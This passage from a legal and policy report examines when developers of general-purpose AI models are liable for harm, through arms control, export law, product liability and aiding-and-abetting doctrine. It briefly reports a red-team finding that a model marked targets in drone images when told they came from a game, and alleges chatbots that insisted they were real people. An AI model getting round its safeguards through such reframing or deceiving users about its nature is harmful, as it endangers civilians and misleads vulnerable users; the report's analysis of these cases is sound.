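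All three countries are trying to buy faster. The American Replicator programme, launched in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and used a purchasing route that bypasses the usual federal rules. A 2022 Pentagon plan had called for standard contract terms on independent testing, performance monitoring and remedies for systems that fail its ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin could not establish from public documents how such guidance works on a shorter timetable. Britain's 2024 procurement reform set limits of five years for equipment and three for digital programmes, but did not explain how the country's commitments on responsible AI would apply. In November 2025, Britain began a trial of a common platform for testing AI models against the defence ministry's own standards. The study offers good reasons to set such requirements through procurement,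 but little evidence yet that any state has done so successfully.

For a general-purpose model, the contract could require the developer to share test results for conditions like the buyer's and to give notice before changing versions. It could also require the buyer to report how many mistakes its officers catch.

If a contract allows "all lawful uses" of a model, somebody has to decide whether each use is lawful. A weapons review is supposed to do this. A developer that gives up its own restrictions and relies on the law is therefore relying on a review that it probably cannot see and that, in the US, may cover only weapons in the narrow sense.

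### Chemicals and weapon parts

Article 36 concerns the weapons a state gets for itself. Arms-control treaties also require states to limit what companies make and sell, and some explicitly cover ordinary ingredients and parts.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons largely by purpose. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine meant for a waterworks is lawful, but it becomes a chemical weapon if someone puts it in a bomb. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas. An ink manufacturer may buy it, but an order for a hundred times what its ink requires would not fit that purpose. The Convention covers munitions and related equipment, by contrast,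 only if they are specifically designed for chemical warfare. States must make these prohibitions binding on people and companies, including through criminal law.

The purpose test suits a general-purpose AI model because the same model can summarise a tenancy agreement or a target file. The rule on quantity also has a counterpart, since a developer can check whether the size of a customer's bill fits the customer's stated purpose.

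The Convention, however, rests on an agreement that nobody may use the finished product. States have no such agreement about software that recommends targets to a person. To apply a purpose test to models, they would first have to decide which purposes to forbid. For now, developers list forbidden uses in their own usage policies, and a customer with enough bargaining power can negotiate exemptions.

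The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, uses a much narrower rule. Its members must control exports of eight kinds of conventional arms, from tanks and warships to small arms. Article 4 extends this to parts and components if they are exported in a form that makes it possible to assemble one of those weapons. An exporter therefore can't avoid the treaty by shipping a tank in pieces. Before approving an export, a member must consider the risk that the buyer will use the arms for serious violations of the law of armed conflict.

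A language model falls outside this rule because it is not a part from which arms such as tanks can be assembled, and software for analysing intelligence is not among the eight kinds of arms the treaty covers. The treaty still shows how a state could assess a supplier's customer as well as its product. The US signed the treaty in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not become a party.

### Design, content and end use in US export law

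US export law has more detailed tests for parts. The State Department controls military items, and the Commerce Department controls most other sensitive goods, software and technology. Both apply a design test, called *specially designed*, to many parts.

The test has two stages. The first covers a part or piece of software if it is for use in or with an item on the control list, or if its development gave it the properties that make such an item worth controlling. The second excludes certain parts, including those a company developed for general purposes without knowing they would go into a particular product or type of product. The company needs documents from the time of development to prove this.

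An ordinary base model would have a good claim to release from control because its developer trained it for thousands of unrelated uses, but a version that the developer tuned for a particular weapon system would not. This matches the distinction between standard and tailored products, and it is fairly easy to apply because the developer knows what it trained the model to do. But it doesn't account for the harm that an untailored model can do. By all accounts, Claude needed no weapon-specific design to summarise documents in Maven.

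The Commerce Department also has a minimum-content rule. When a foreign company puts controlled American parts into its own product and sends that product to another country, US law applies only if those parts make up more than a certain share of the product's value. The limit is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few under embargo, such as Iran. Only parts that would themselves need a US licence for that destination count:

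share = value of controlled US content / value of the finished product

Suppose a Norwegian company sells a surveillance unit for $40,000. The unit contains American chips worth $6,000 and a copy of an American model, licensed for $2,000. If both would need a US licence for the destination, the share is

(6,000 + 2,000) / 40,000 = 20%

Under this rule, the company can export the unit to most countries without US permission, but not to Iran. The share can change even if the unit can do the same work. If the developer raised its licence fee to $5,000 and the Norwegian company kept its own price unchanged, the share would rise to 27.5%, and US law would apply to exports elsewhere too. If the unit instead contacted the model over the internet, the company would not be exporting a copy of the model, and the share would fall to 15%. The share would also be 15% with an open-weight model, because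 these regulations don't cover published software.

A model's share of a system's value is a poor guide to what it contributes, because a cheap model may perform most of the system's functions and its price may halve within a year. Even for chips, the rule determines only whether American law still applies to a part abroad, not whether the part's maker shares responsibility for the result. Some items have no minimum. An American military part, for example, generally stays under State Department control inside a foreign product, however small its share of the value.

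*Military end-use* rules depend on who the customer is and how it plans to use the item. An exporter needs a licence for certain ordinary goods and software if it knows they are intended for military use, or for a military user, in certain countries, including China. Military use includes building the item into a weapon or other military equipment. The EU has a comparable rule for countries under an arms embargo. An exporter that is aware its product will go into military equipment there must tell the authorities, who decide whether the export needs a licence.

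For this purpose, American law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. The Commerce Department's guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. These rules weaken the incentive for developers to avoid learning how customers use their models. A zero-retention agreement would not necessarily count as deliberate avoidance, since confidentiality is an ordinary reason for it. A developer would have a much weaker excuse if it stopped asking military customers about their plans because it feared the answers.

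Of these tests, intended use fits a general-purpose model best. The design test works for versions that a developer has adapted to a military job, and the content test hardly works. The intended-use test is still incomplete, because export officials mainly need to know who the user is and whether the purpose is military. A system with a lawful purpose can still be badly built, and an exporter can answer both questions correctly without learning how long anyone spends checking a target.

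### Model weights and remote access

The US government also tried to control models by their power. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Under such a threshold, a model counts as dangerous whoever buys it, so the rule would not have helped to distinguish careful customers from reckless ones.

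Hosted access is harder to fit into export law, because the weights stay on the developer's servers and the foreign customer receives only the model's answers. The Commerce Department has held since 2009 that a company does not export computers or software merely by letting people use computing power over a network. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote use of controlled technology. Existing rules already require an American company to get a licence before providing services that it knows may help military intelligence organisations in China, Russia and several other countries, even if no software crosses a border.

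How strict these controls are depends little on how much a developer can see or prevent. Sending a closed model's weights abroad is an export, although the developer may then see nothing of their use. Providing hosted access mostly isn't an export, although the developer can monitor it and cut it off. The regulations don't cover open-weight models once their developers have published them, although nobody can recall them.

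Export law also does little to control what a developer supplies to its own government. A US company that delivers a model to the Pentagon inside the United States exports nothing, so it needs no export licence, and no licensing official asks how the model will be used. For Claude in Maven, the remaining controls were the Pentagon's own review policy and the contract.

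## When is the supplier of a component liable for the finished product?

Officials carry out weapons reviews and grant export licences before anyone comes to harm, while *product liability* applies afterwards. It lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from the companies that made or sold it, often without proving that anyone was careless. American courts have long dealt with suppliers whose parts ended up in somebody else's dangerous machine, and they mostly side with the supplier. The supplier is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in building it into the product. Courts have barely begun to apply these rules to AI models. The best-known American case ended in a settlement, and the European Union's new rules, which expressly cover software, apply only from 9 December 2026.

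### A press without its light curtain

In 1996 McArthur Davis, a labourer, was working on a line of metal presses at a Sharp factory in Memphis. Komatsu had made the presses, and another firm, Orii, had designed the line's layout to Sharp's specifications. Each press had a *light curtain*, an infrared beam across the front that stopped the line if anything broke it. At the last press, the layout put a robot in the path of the beam, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. Davis reached in to remove a scrap of metal. A colleague restarted the line from the main control panel, and the press crushed Davis's hand.

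Davis sued both suppliers and settled with Orii. A federal court ruled for Komatsu, and the appeals court then asked the Tennessee Supreme Court what state law said about suppliers of parts. Drowota (2001), in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, answered for a unanimous court that Tennessee follows the *component parts doctrine*. The court took its wording from section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American case law that judges often adopt. Under section 5, a supplier is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

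1. The part is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participates in integrating the part into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and the product's defect causes the harm.

Davis's own expert criticised the line rather than the press itself, which left little basis for the first route to liability. The second route requires substantial participation. Under the official comments to section 5, a supplier substantially participates if it designs a part to work specifically in the customer's product, helps change the product so that the part fits, or plays a large role in choosing the part. Building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical help and advice about it is not enough by itself. A Komatsu technician had installed the presses, but installation looks more like technical help than design.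 The Tennessee court answered only the question of law, so it did not decide whether Komatsu was liable to Davis.

### Why suppliers of ordinary parts rarely pay

Courts mainly worry that holding the supplier liable would make two companies do the same job. The firm that designs the finished product is already responsible for it. If the supplier were responsible too, it would have to learn enough about the product to check the designer's decisions. One court Drowota quotes feared that suppliers would need an expert in every customer's line of business. Another thought that the drawbacks, including lost innovation, outweighed the benefit of giving injured people "an additional pocket to look to for recovery".

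An earlier Tennessee case shows that this protection can apply even when the supplier knows the buyer's plans. A company sold a furnace to a foundry and knew how the foundry planned to install it. The installation left an open pit around the furnace, and a worker fell in. A jury found against the furnace maker, but the judge overturned the verdict because the furnace itself worked properly and the foundry had created the pit. In another case, the court excused a lumber supplier whose wood went into bleachers that collapsed, partly because the supplier did not know what the buyer was building. Knowledge of the buyer's plans therefore matters, but less than taking part in the design.

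Suppliers of raw materials get the same protection. A federal court in Tennessee held that the supplier of a sound material for a medical device had no duty to work out how the device maker might make it dangerous. California applies one rule to both parts and materials, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*. Having to research a warning for each finished product could also cost a supplier more than it earns from the material. A sack of plastic pellets, for example, may sell for a few dollars and go into a thousand different products.

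In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about raw asbestos, the California Supreme Court accepted that a supplier can meet its duty to warn eventual users by warning its immediate customer, or by selling to a customer that it knows understands the danger. In either case, the supplier must reasonably rely on that customer to pass the warning on.

A general-purpose model has at least as many uses as plastic pellets. If a developer had 100,000 business customers, spending one working day reviewing each one's product would occupy about 450 people for a year. Yet the argument about expertise assumes that the customer understands the part at least as well as the supplier does. A foundry understands hot metal, but an integrator often cannot tell in advance that a model drops letters from long files. The developer can test for this once on behalf of all its customers. The informed-buyer rule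 would suit a developer that gives customers its error rates for bad scans and long documents much better than one that publishes only a flattering average.

Under section 5, a developer can also review a customer's plans and advise on the model's limits with little extra risk of liability, provided that it doesn't start designing the customer's product. Asking questions is riskier under tests that depend on what the developer knew.

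### The case against Google

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk with chatbots that play characters, and it was then rated for ages 12 and over. According to his mother, he became addicted to it within months, grew withdrawn and fell in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which made the app, along with the company's two founders and Google.

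Garcia alleged that Google had done much more than invest in the company. The founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, an early conversational model. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". The founders began working on their own company while still at Google and left that November. Garcia also alleged that the app's underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google". In 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model, and rehired both founders.

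In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed, including the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component part. She applied the two routes from section 5, which Florida's courts had already used, and relied mainly on the second.

Conway reasoned that Google would not have supplied a part if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. She compared this to a drug company whose rival copies its label. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and Conway found that allegation sufficient to claim that Google had supplied a part.

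Conway judged Google's participation by the cloud service it supplied. Garcia said the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips, and Conway saw this as evidence of considerable involvement. Garcia identified the model's humanlike manner as the defect. The characters stuttered, appeared to type and often insisted that they were real people. According to the complaint, this led her son to trust them as he might have trusted a person.

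The reasoning about the cloud service is the weakest part of the ruling. Conway distinguished an earlier case in which a company designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, yet the court found no substantial participation. Renting out computers seems to involve a company less in a product's design than that did. The comments to section 5 also exclude stand-alone technical services, and Conway did not discuss that exclusion. Garcia had a better argument if Google built the model and its engineers adapted it for the app, but that was the allegation she most needed to prove.

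The defendants also argued that product liability did not apply because the app was a service. American courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and they disagree about online platforms. Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. An upstream developer could use this distinction in its defence, since a general-purpose model often contributes text to a product. The claimant in the benefits case would do better to complain about a model design that loses information in long files than about what one summary said.

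Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025), its spokesperson called Google and Character.AI "entirely separate" and denied that Google had designed, built or run the app or supplied any part of it. According to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*, Google also said it had only a licence and no ownership stake.

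No court ever tested that denial. Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true and ask only whether they made a plausible claim. She decided that Florida law might make Google liable if it had done what Garcia alleged. She did not find that Google's model was in the app, that the app was defective or that the app caused the death. Google could have challenged each point later with evidence. The defendants had no automatic right to appeal at that stage, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. A ruling by one federal trial judge also does not bind other courts.

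The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, as did families with similar cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that the court documents did not disclose the terms. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* described the settlement as pending in late February, when lawyers were still arguing over fees. The earlier ruling therefore shows that a claim against a model's alleged supplier can survive the first challenge, but it sets no precedent on whether such a claim can win.

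Eric Goldman, a law professor, feared in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling could make any company that lets others integrate its model strictly liable for whatever they build. Developers might then offer only their own products and shut out independent firms. If section 5 applies as written, this is too pessimistic, because a company that sells a sound model on standard terms is liable under neither route. The concern is more realistic if other judges treat ordinary cloud service as substantial participation, since almost every hosted model comes with such service.

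### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

The directive lists software as a product, which avoids the argument over whether it is a product or a service. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, the preamble mentions AI systems and notes that a company may sell software on its own or as a component. A *component* can be intangible, and it can be a digital service that the product needs to work. A model that the integrator reaches over the internet could therefore qualify, as could a downloaded copy. The difference between the two matters a great deal under US export law.

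The maker of a component is liable if the component was defective, made the finished product defective, and was included with the product maker's consent. The maker of the finished product is also liable if a component makes it defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider its foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.

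Suppose a software firm sells hospitals a program that uses a general-purpose model to turn doctors' notes into medication lists. One list omits a penicillin allergy, a nurse relies on it, and a patient suffers €300,000 of damage.

If the model received the allergy information and left it out, a court might find both the program and the model defective. The patient could then demand the full €300,000 from either company. If the developer paid everything and the court assigned it a third of the responsibility, the developer could try to recover €200,000 from the software firm under national law. If the firm had gone bankrupt, the developer would bear the whole loss. The nurse's mistake would not reduce what either company owed the patient, and neither company could use a contract to limit its liability to the patient.

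The result changes if the firm's program sent the model only the first page of each note, and the allergy was on the second. The directive gives a component maker a defence if the defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions the component maker received from the product's maker. The developer would have to prove this, but the firm's code should make that easy. A badly written prompt is slightly harder to classify, because the firm gives that instruction to the model rather than to the company that made it. The prompt is most naturally read as part of the product's design, so the defence still applies.

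A developer might also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence helps less when outsiders can find the weakness through ordinary testing. Vals AI, for example, found one by telling models that battlefield images came from a game.

Evidence may matter more than any of these rules. An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once they make a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

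A developer with a zero-retention agreement may have no record of the prompt that led to the injury, and the directive does not expressly penalise it for never having stored the prompt. A court could still ask for the developer's test results. The hospital or the software firm is more likely to have the note and list, so a patient who wants to show which company made the mistake will often need records from all three.

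The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model would normally qualify. A large company that publishes a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services might not, because the directive treats supply in the course of business as commercial even if it is free. Courts will have to decide which suppliers qualify. If an exempt model is built into a commercial product, the maker of that product remains liable for it.

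The directive's biggest limit is that it covers only certain kinds of harm: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover the loss of benefits or a home, so the claimant in the benefits case could use it only if the episode also caused a listed harm, such as a medically recognised illness. People wrongly refused a loan or a job by an algorithm would mostly have to rely on other law.

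The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules, including on how to assign responsibility along the supply chain. The Parliament's centrist groups were divided over such rules in October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. One Green member complained that nobody praises an exploding phone charger as innovation.

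### National laws that are not ready

Directives mostly work through national laws, and many governments are late in passing them. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing theirs. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany was among the furthest along. Its parliament first debated a bill in March, and the law was planned to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

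In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law. Judges should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. A patient in Vilnius may therefore have a clearer claim over a faulty medication list than a patient in Vienna.

Countries are not allowed to make the rules much stricter or looser, but some differences will remain. Finland will not let companies defend themselves by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have also proposed making it easier to presume a defect in technically complex cases, though Reed Smith doubts that the directive clearly permits this. The easier presumption could matter more to an AI developer, because few patients can afford to hire an expert to examine a model.

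### Defective or merely versatile?

Steel is not defective just because it can be made into a knife. Developers can make the same argument about a model that follows a harmful instruction, since most of a model's value lies in following instructions that nobody anticipated. But a developer can train a model to refuse some requests, while a steel mill can't design steel to prevent its use in knives. A model's response to harmful requests is therefore partly a design choice, which courts can judge.

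Many American courts call a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk without making the product much less useful. For a model, the result depends on what the request reveals. If someone asks for a message that impersonates a named bank and collects passwords, refusing makes the model almost no less useful. If other models reliably refuse and this one does not, a claimant has a decent argument that the design is defective.

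Refusing to list unexplained payments would not improve the design of a model that summarises benefits cases, because a legal aid charity might need the same list to help its clients. When the harm depends on facts outside the prompt, it makes more sense to treat the model as versatile and examine what the developer knew about its customer.

Most of the hard cases lie between these two. One involves GPT-6 Astra, which marked targets in Vals AI's drone images far more often when the researchers called the images a game. A light curtain would be badly designed if someone could disable it by misdescribing the factory. But makers of real video games have good reason to want a model that marks soldiers in pictures. A claimant would need to show that the developer could have made the model tell real photographs from game images without spoiling that use. Another model's low score would not prove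 this by itself.

Legal writers disagree about whether courts should attempt this at all. Goldman would rule it out because he thinks that product liability should cover only physical goods and that an app's design cannot be separated from its content. His view has some support in American law, but EU legislation rejects it for software. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, grants that strict liability for AI can look appealing because it compensates visible harm, but sees "epistemological arrogance" in it, as JURIST reports. He argues that courts see the injured person but not the people the same system helped, so they may discourage systems that do more good than harm. This is a strong objection to making developers pay for every harm, but a weaker one to the component parts doctrine, which requires either a defect or substantial participation.

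*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* takes a middle position. It applies the law on parts and raw materials to AI, but distinguishes between programming, fine-tuning and implementation, and would have courts weigh each firm's participation and the context in which the system runs. This approach fits the facts better than a single rule for all models, but a developer that has to weigh half a dozen factors for each customer cannot easily predict whether a court will agree with its assessment.

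Adapting a model for a customer can make the developer liable for the customer's product. Under the comments to section 5, building a part to the buyer's specification does not count as participating in the product's design, but designing a part to work specifically in that product does. Making a version of a model with fewer refusals at a customer's request could be either. The developer has followed a specification if the customer only named a refusal rate, but it has helped design the customer's system if its engineers studied that system and tuned the model to suit it.

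Even then, families in Minab would face a separate obstacle in an American court. In 1988 a US warship with the Aegis air-defence system shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and companies behind the system, claiming that its design was defective. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims, reasoning that tort law imposes no duty of care towards people targeted by armed forces in combat. A court that followed *Koohi* might never consider whether a model in Maven was defective.

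### Proposals to change who pays

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, July 2026) is a draft law for US states to adopt, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. It would classify "frontier models" as products and their developers as manufacturers. A model would count as a frontier model if it can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if it ran without meaningful human control. This definition could include many ordinary general-purpose models.

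The developers and distributors of a defective model, and the firms that use or integrate it, would be jointly liable for harm if their conduct was a proximate (sufficiently close) cause of it. Courts would divide the cost according to how much each company contributed to the harm, its role in the defect, its access to information about the risks and how close it was to the harm. Contracts that make customers cover the developer's liability would be void. Tsalidis argues that developers now use such contracts to pass the risk to firms that cannot properly test or control the model.

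A developer could avoid manufacturer status by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning, prompts and connections to other data would not count, and neither would changes that the developer should have known its release would make possible. This last exclusion matters for open-weight models, because developers know that some people will fine-tune them to remove safeguards.

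Applying these rules to the same facts shows how they differ. The table assumes that the injury is physical and that the court treats the model as a product.

| What went wrong | Section 5 | EU directive | Future of Life Institute draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out vital facts that it should have reported | Developer liable if this is a defect | Developer and integrator liable together | Developer liable if the model is defective; others may share liability |
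| The model is sound, but the integrator sends it only half the file | Developer not liable unless it helped design the product | Developer has a defence, which it must prove | Developer not liable unless a court finds the model defective |
| The model is sound, but its developer helped design an unsafe product | Developer liable | Developer probably not liable, unless it counts as a maker of the whole product | Depends on whether the model itself is defective |
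| A customer removes an open-weight model's safeguards | Depends on whether easy removal is a design defect | The customer may become a manufacturer; the developer can argue that the defect came later | Developer stays a manufacturer if it should have foreseen the change |

The third row shows a gap in the European rules. The directive has no direct equivalent of the American rule on substantial participation, so a developer can help design a harmful system around a sound model and argue that its component was not defective. A claimant would have to persuade the court that the developer was also a maker of the finished product.

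Under the draft, courts deciding whether a model was defective would consider the developer's testing, security and misuse safeguards, and whether people could realistically understand the model's actions and stop them in time. Courts could then take inadequate human review into account even where someone had formally approved each decision, such as an official with less than three minutes for each file. But the operator sets the number of files and hires the officials, so the same model could look safe at a hospital and defective at an understaffed agency. Drowota's reason for sparing suppliers applies fully here, because the developer would have to assess staffing in organisations it does not run.

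The record-keeping rule is also hard to reconcile with how developers supply their models. Developers would have to keep evidence, including logs of model behaviour, for at least six years after deployment or release. If records were missing, a court could infer that their contents would have hurt the developer's case. This closes the gap that zero retention leaves in the European rules. However, large companies objected when Anthropic wanted to keep their prompts for 30 days, and a developer that sells through Amazon Bedrock or publishes its weights may never receive the logs. A rule limited to the developer's own test results would be more practical, because the developer could keep those for six years without much trouble.

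Another problem is that the draft act would apply to harm that occurs after it takes effect, even if the developer released the model years earlier. A developer can update or withdraw a hosted model, but it can't recall downloaded copies. However, the draft keeps older doctrines of defectiveness and requires a causal link, so a developer would not automatically be liable for every misuse of those copies.

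Members of Congress have proposed changes in opposite directions. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. A firm that deploys a system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. Because the bill would set federal standards, claimants would depend less on how each state defines a product. McGinnis's objection applies to the bill's strict-liability provisions, and Goldman's concern that developers may stop supplying their models applies to the whole bill.

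Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work for clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model's design, abilities and limitations, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. In effect, the bill turns the informed-buyer rule into a form of immunity. That is reasonable where the published information lets a doctor recognise a likely mistake, but much less so where the model omits one line from a long record, because the doctor may know that such errors happen and still be unable to spot this one without reading the whole record.

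## When does supplying a general-purpose tool count as aiding and abetting?

A supplier whose component was sound may escape product liability but still face a claim that it knowingly helped a customer do wrong, which the law calls *aiding and abetting*. This is a form of *secondary liability*, or liability for a wrong that someone else committed, and it can be either a crime or a ground for damages. The usual test requires that someone else committed a wrong, that the supplier knew it was helping, and that its help was substantial. Since 2023 the US Supreme Court has sided with suppliers in four secondary liability cases, though its reasons differed. Courts trying international crimes have sometimes been harsher, and a Dutch trader went to prison for selling an ordinary industrial chemical.

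The first element excludes many cases that product liability covers. If a hurried official stops the wrong claimant's payments because a summary left out a letter, the agency has made a mistake, and there is no wrongful plan that the developer could have joined. But if a minister has ordered the agency to target one ethnic minority, its discrimination is a wrong that a supplier could knowingly assist. Similarly, a deliberate attack on civilians is a war crime, but an honest mistake about what a building is used for generally is not, so nobody can be an accomplice to it.

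### Knowledge and help, weighed together

American courts take much of their approach to aiding and abetting from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Linda Hamilton lived for years with Bernard Welch, who broke into houses and sold what he stole. She kept his books and handled the paperwork for the sales, but never went along on a burglary. In 1980 Welch killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor who had come home and surprised him. A federal appeals court held Hamilton liable for the death because she knew her work served some illegal business, and because violence is a foreseeable result of burglary.

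The court listed six factors for deciding whether help is substantial: the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Congress endorsed this framework in 2016, when it let victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance".

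The Supreme Court applied the framework to technology companies in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023; official summary on Justia). In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that the companies knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms and that their algorithms recommended ISIS videos.

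All nine justices ruled for the companies. They accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some part in ISIS's activities. The claim failed because the companies had not given knowing and substantial help with the attack itself. The Court considered knowledge and help together, so a weaker showing of one requires a stronger showing of the other. For example, a getaway driver helps so much that a rough idea of the robbery may be enough to make him liable, while someone who contributes very little would have to be well aware of the plan.

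The family had weak evidence of both help and knowledge. Billions of people used the platforms, and nobody alleged that ISIS got special treatment or that the gunman had planned the attack there. The algorithms matched any content with any user likely to watch it. The Court compared creating such a platform to creating email or mobile phones. The remaining claim was that the companies had failed to remove ISIS, and the Court would not impose liability for inaction without strong evidence of both help and knowledge. It also found that communications providers have no duty to cut off customers who use their services illegally. The family separately alleged that Google had approved some ISIS videos for a share of advertising revenue, but did not give the sums or describe the videos in its complaint.

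A developer that sells its model to everyone on standard terms has much the same defence, though the comparison with a telephone company is imperfect. A model may write the fraudulent email itself, which is a more direct contribution than a platform makes by passing on what its users write. The platforms also screened almost nothing before users posted it, while large AI developers run automatic checks on each request. Such checks normally count in a developer's favour because they show an effort to prevent misuse. They would count against it if one account kept triggering the same alarm and staff read the alerts but left the account open. The outcome is less clear if nobody reads the alerts, since *Taamneh* did not involve a company whose software had flagged a crime that its employees had not noticed.

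A developer has less protection if it knowingly supplies a terrorist organisation. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* contrasts *Taamneh* with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court read a ban on "material support" broadly enough to cover training in peaceful dispute resolution. To commit that offence, a supplier must know who the customer is but need not know of any planned attack.

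### Gun makers and the dealers two steps away

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers for aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. It chose that theory because a federal statute shields gun makers from most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of their products, including ordinary negligence claims. The statute makes an exception when a manufacturer knowingly broke a law on gun sales and that violation caused the harm, and aiding an illegal sale could qualify. A lower court let some of the claims proceed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2025, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit but Denies Blanket Immunity*.

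In an opinion quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), Justice Kagan draws several principles from earlier cases. Aiding and abetting usually concerns specific wrongful acts, and a claim that a supplier aided a whole category of misconduct needs evidence of correspondingly extensive involvement. Failing to act rarely counts as aiding unless the supplier had an independent duty to act. A merchant who sells to everybody is not liable for every crime committed with its goods, even if it knows some buyers will commit them.

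Kagan contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor, John Tate. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Direct Sales sold Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which over a year came to 300 to 360 times that amount of morphine. The pharmacy gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Supreme Court upheld its conviction in 1943.

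Mexico could show nothing similar. By its own account, the manufacturers sold to everybody on the same terms. They sold to distributors, which sold to the dealers, and Mexico never claimed that the distributors were not independent. It gave no reason to think that manufacturers tracked individual dealers two levels down, and it did not name the dealers itself. The U.S. Supreme Court said that such a general accusation about unidentified dealers set "a high bar". Mexico also complained that some guns had Spanish names and pictures from Mexican history, but those could appeal to millions of law-abiding buyers as well as to cartels.

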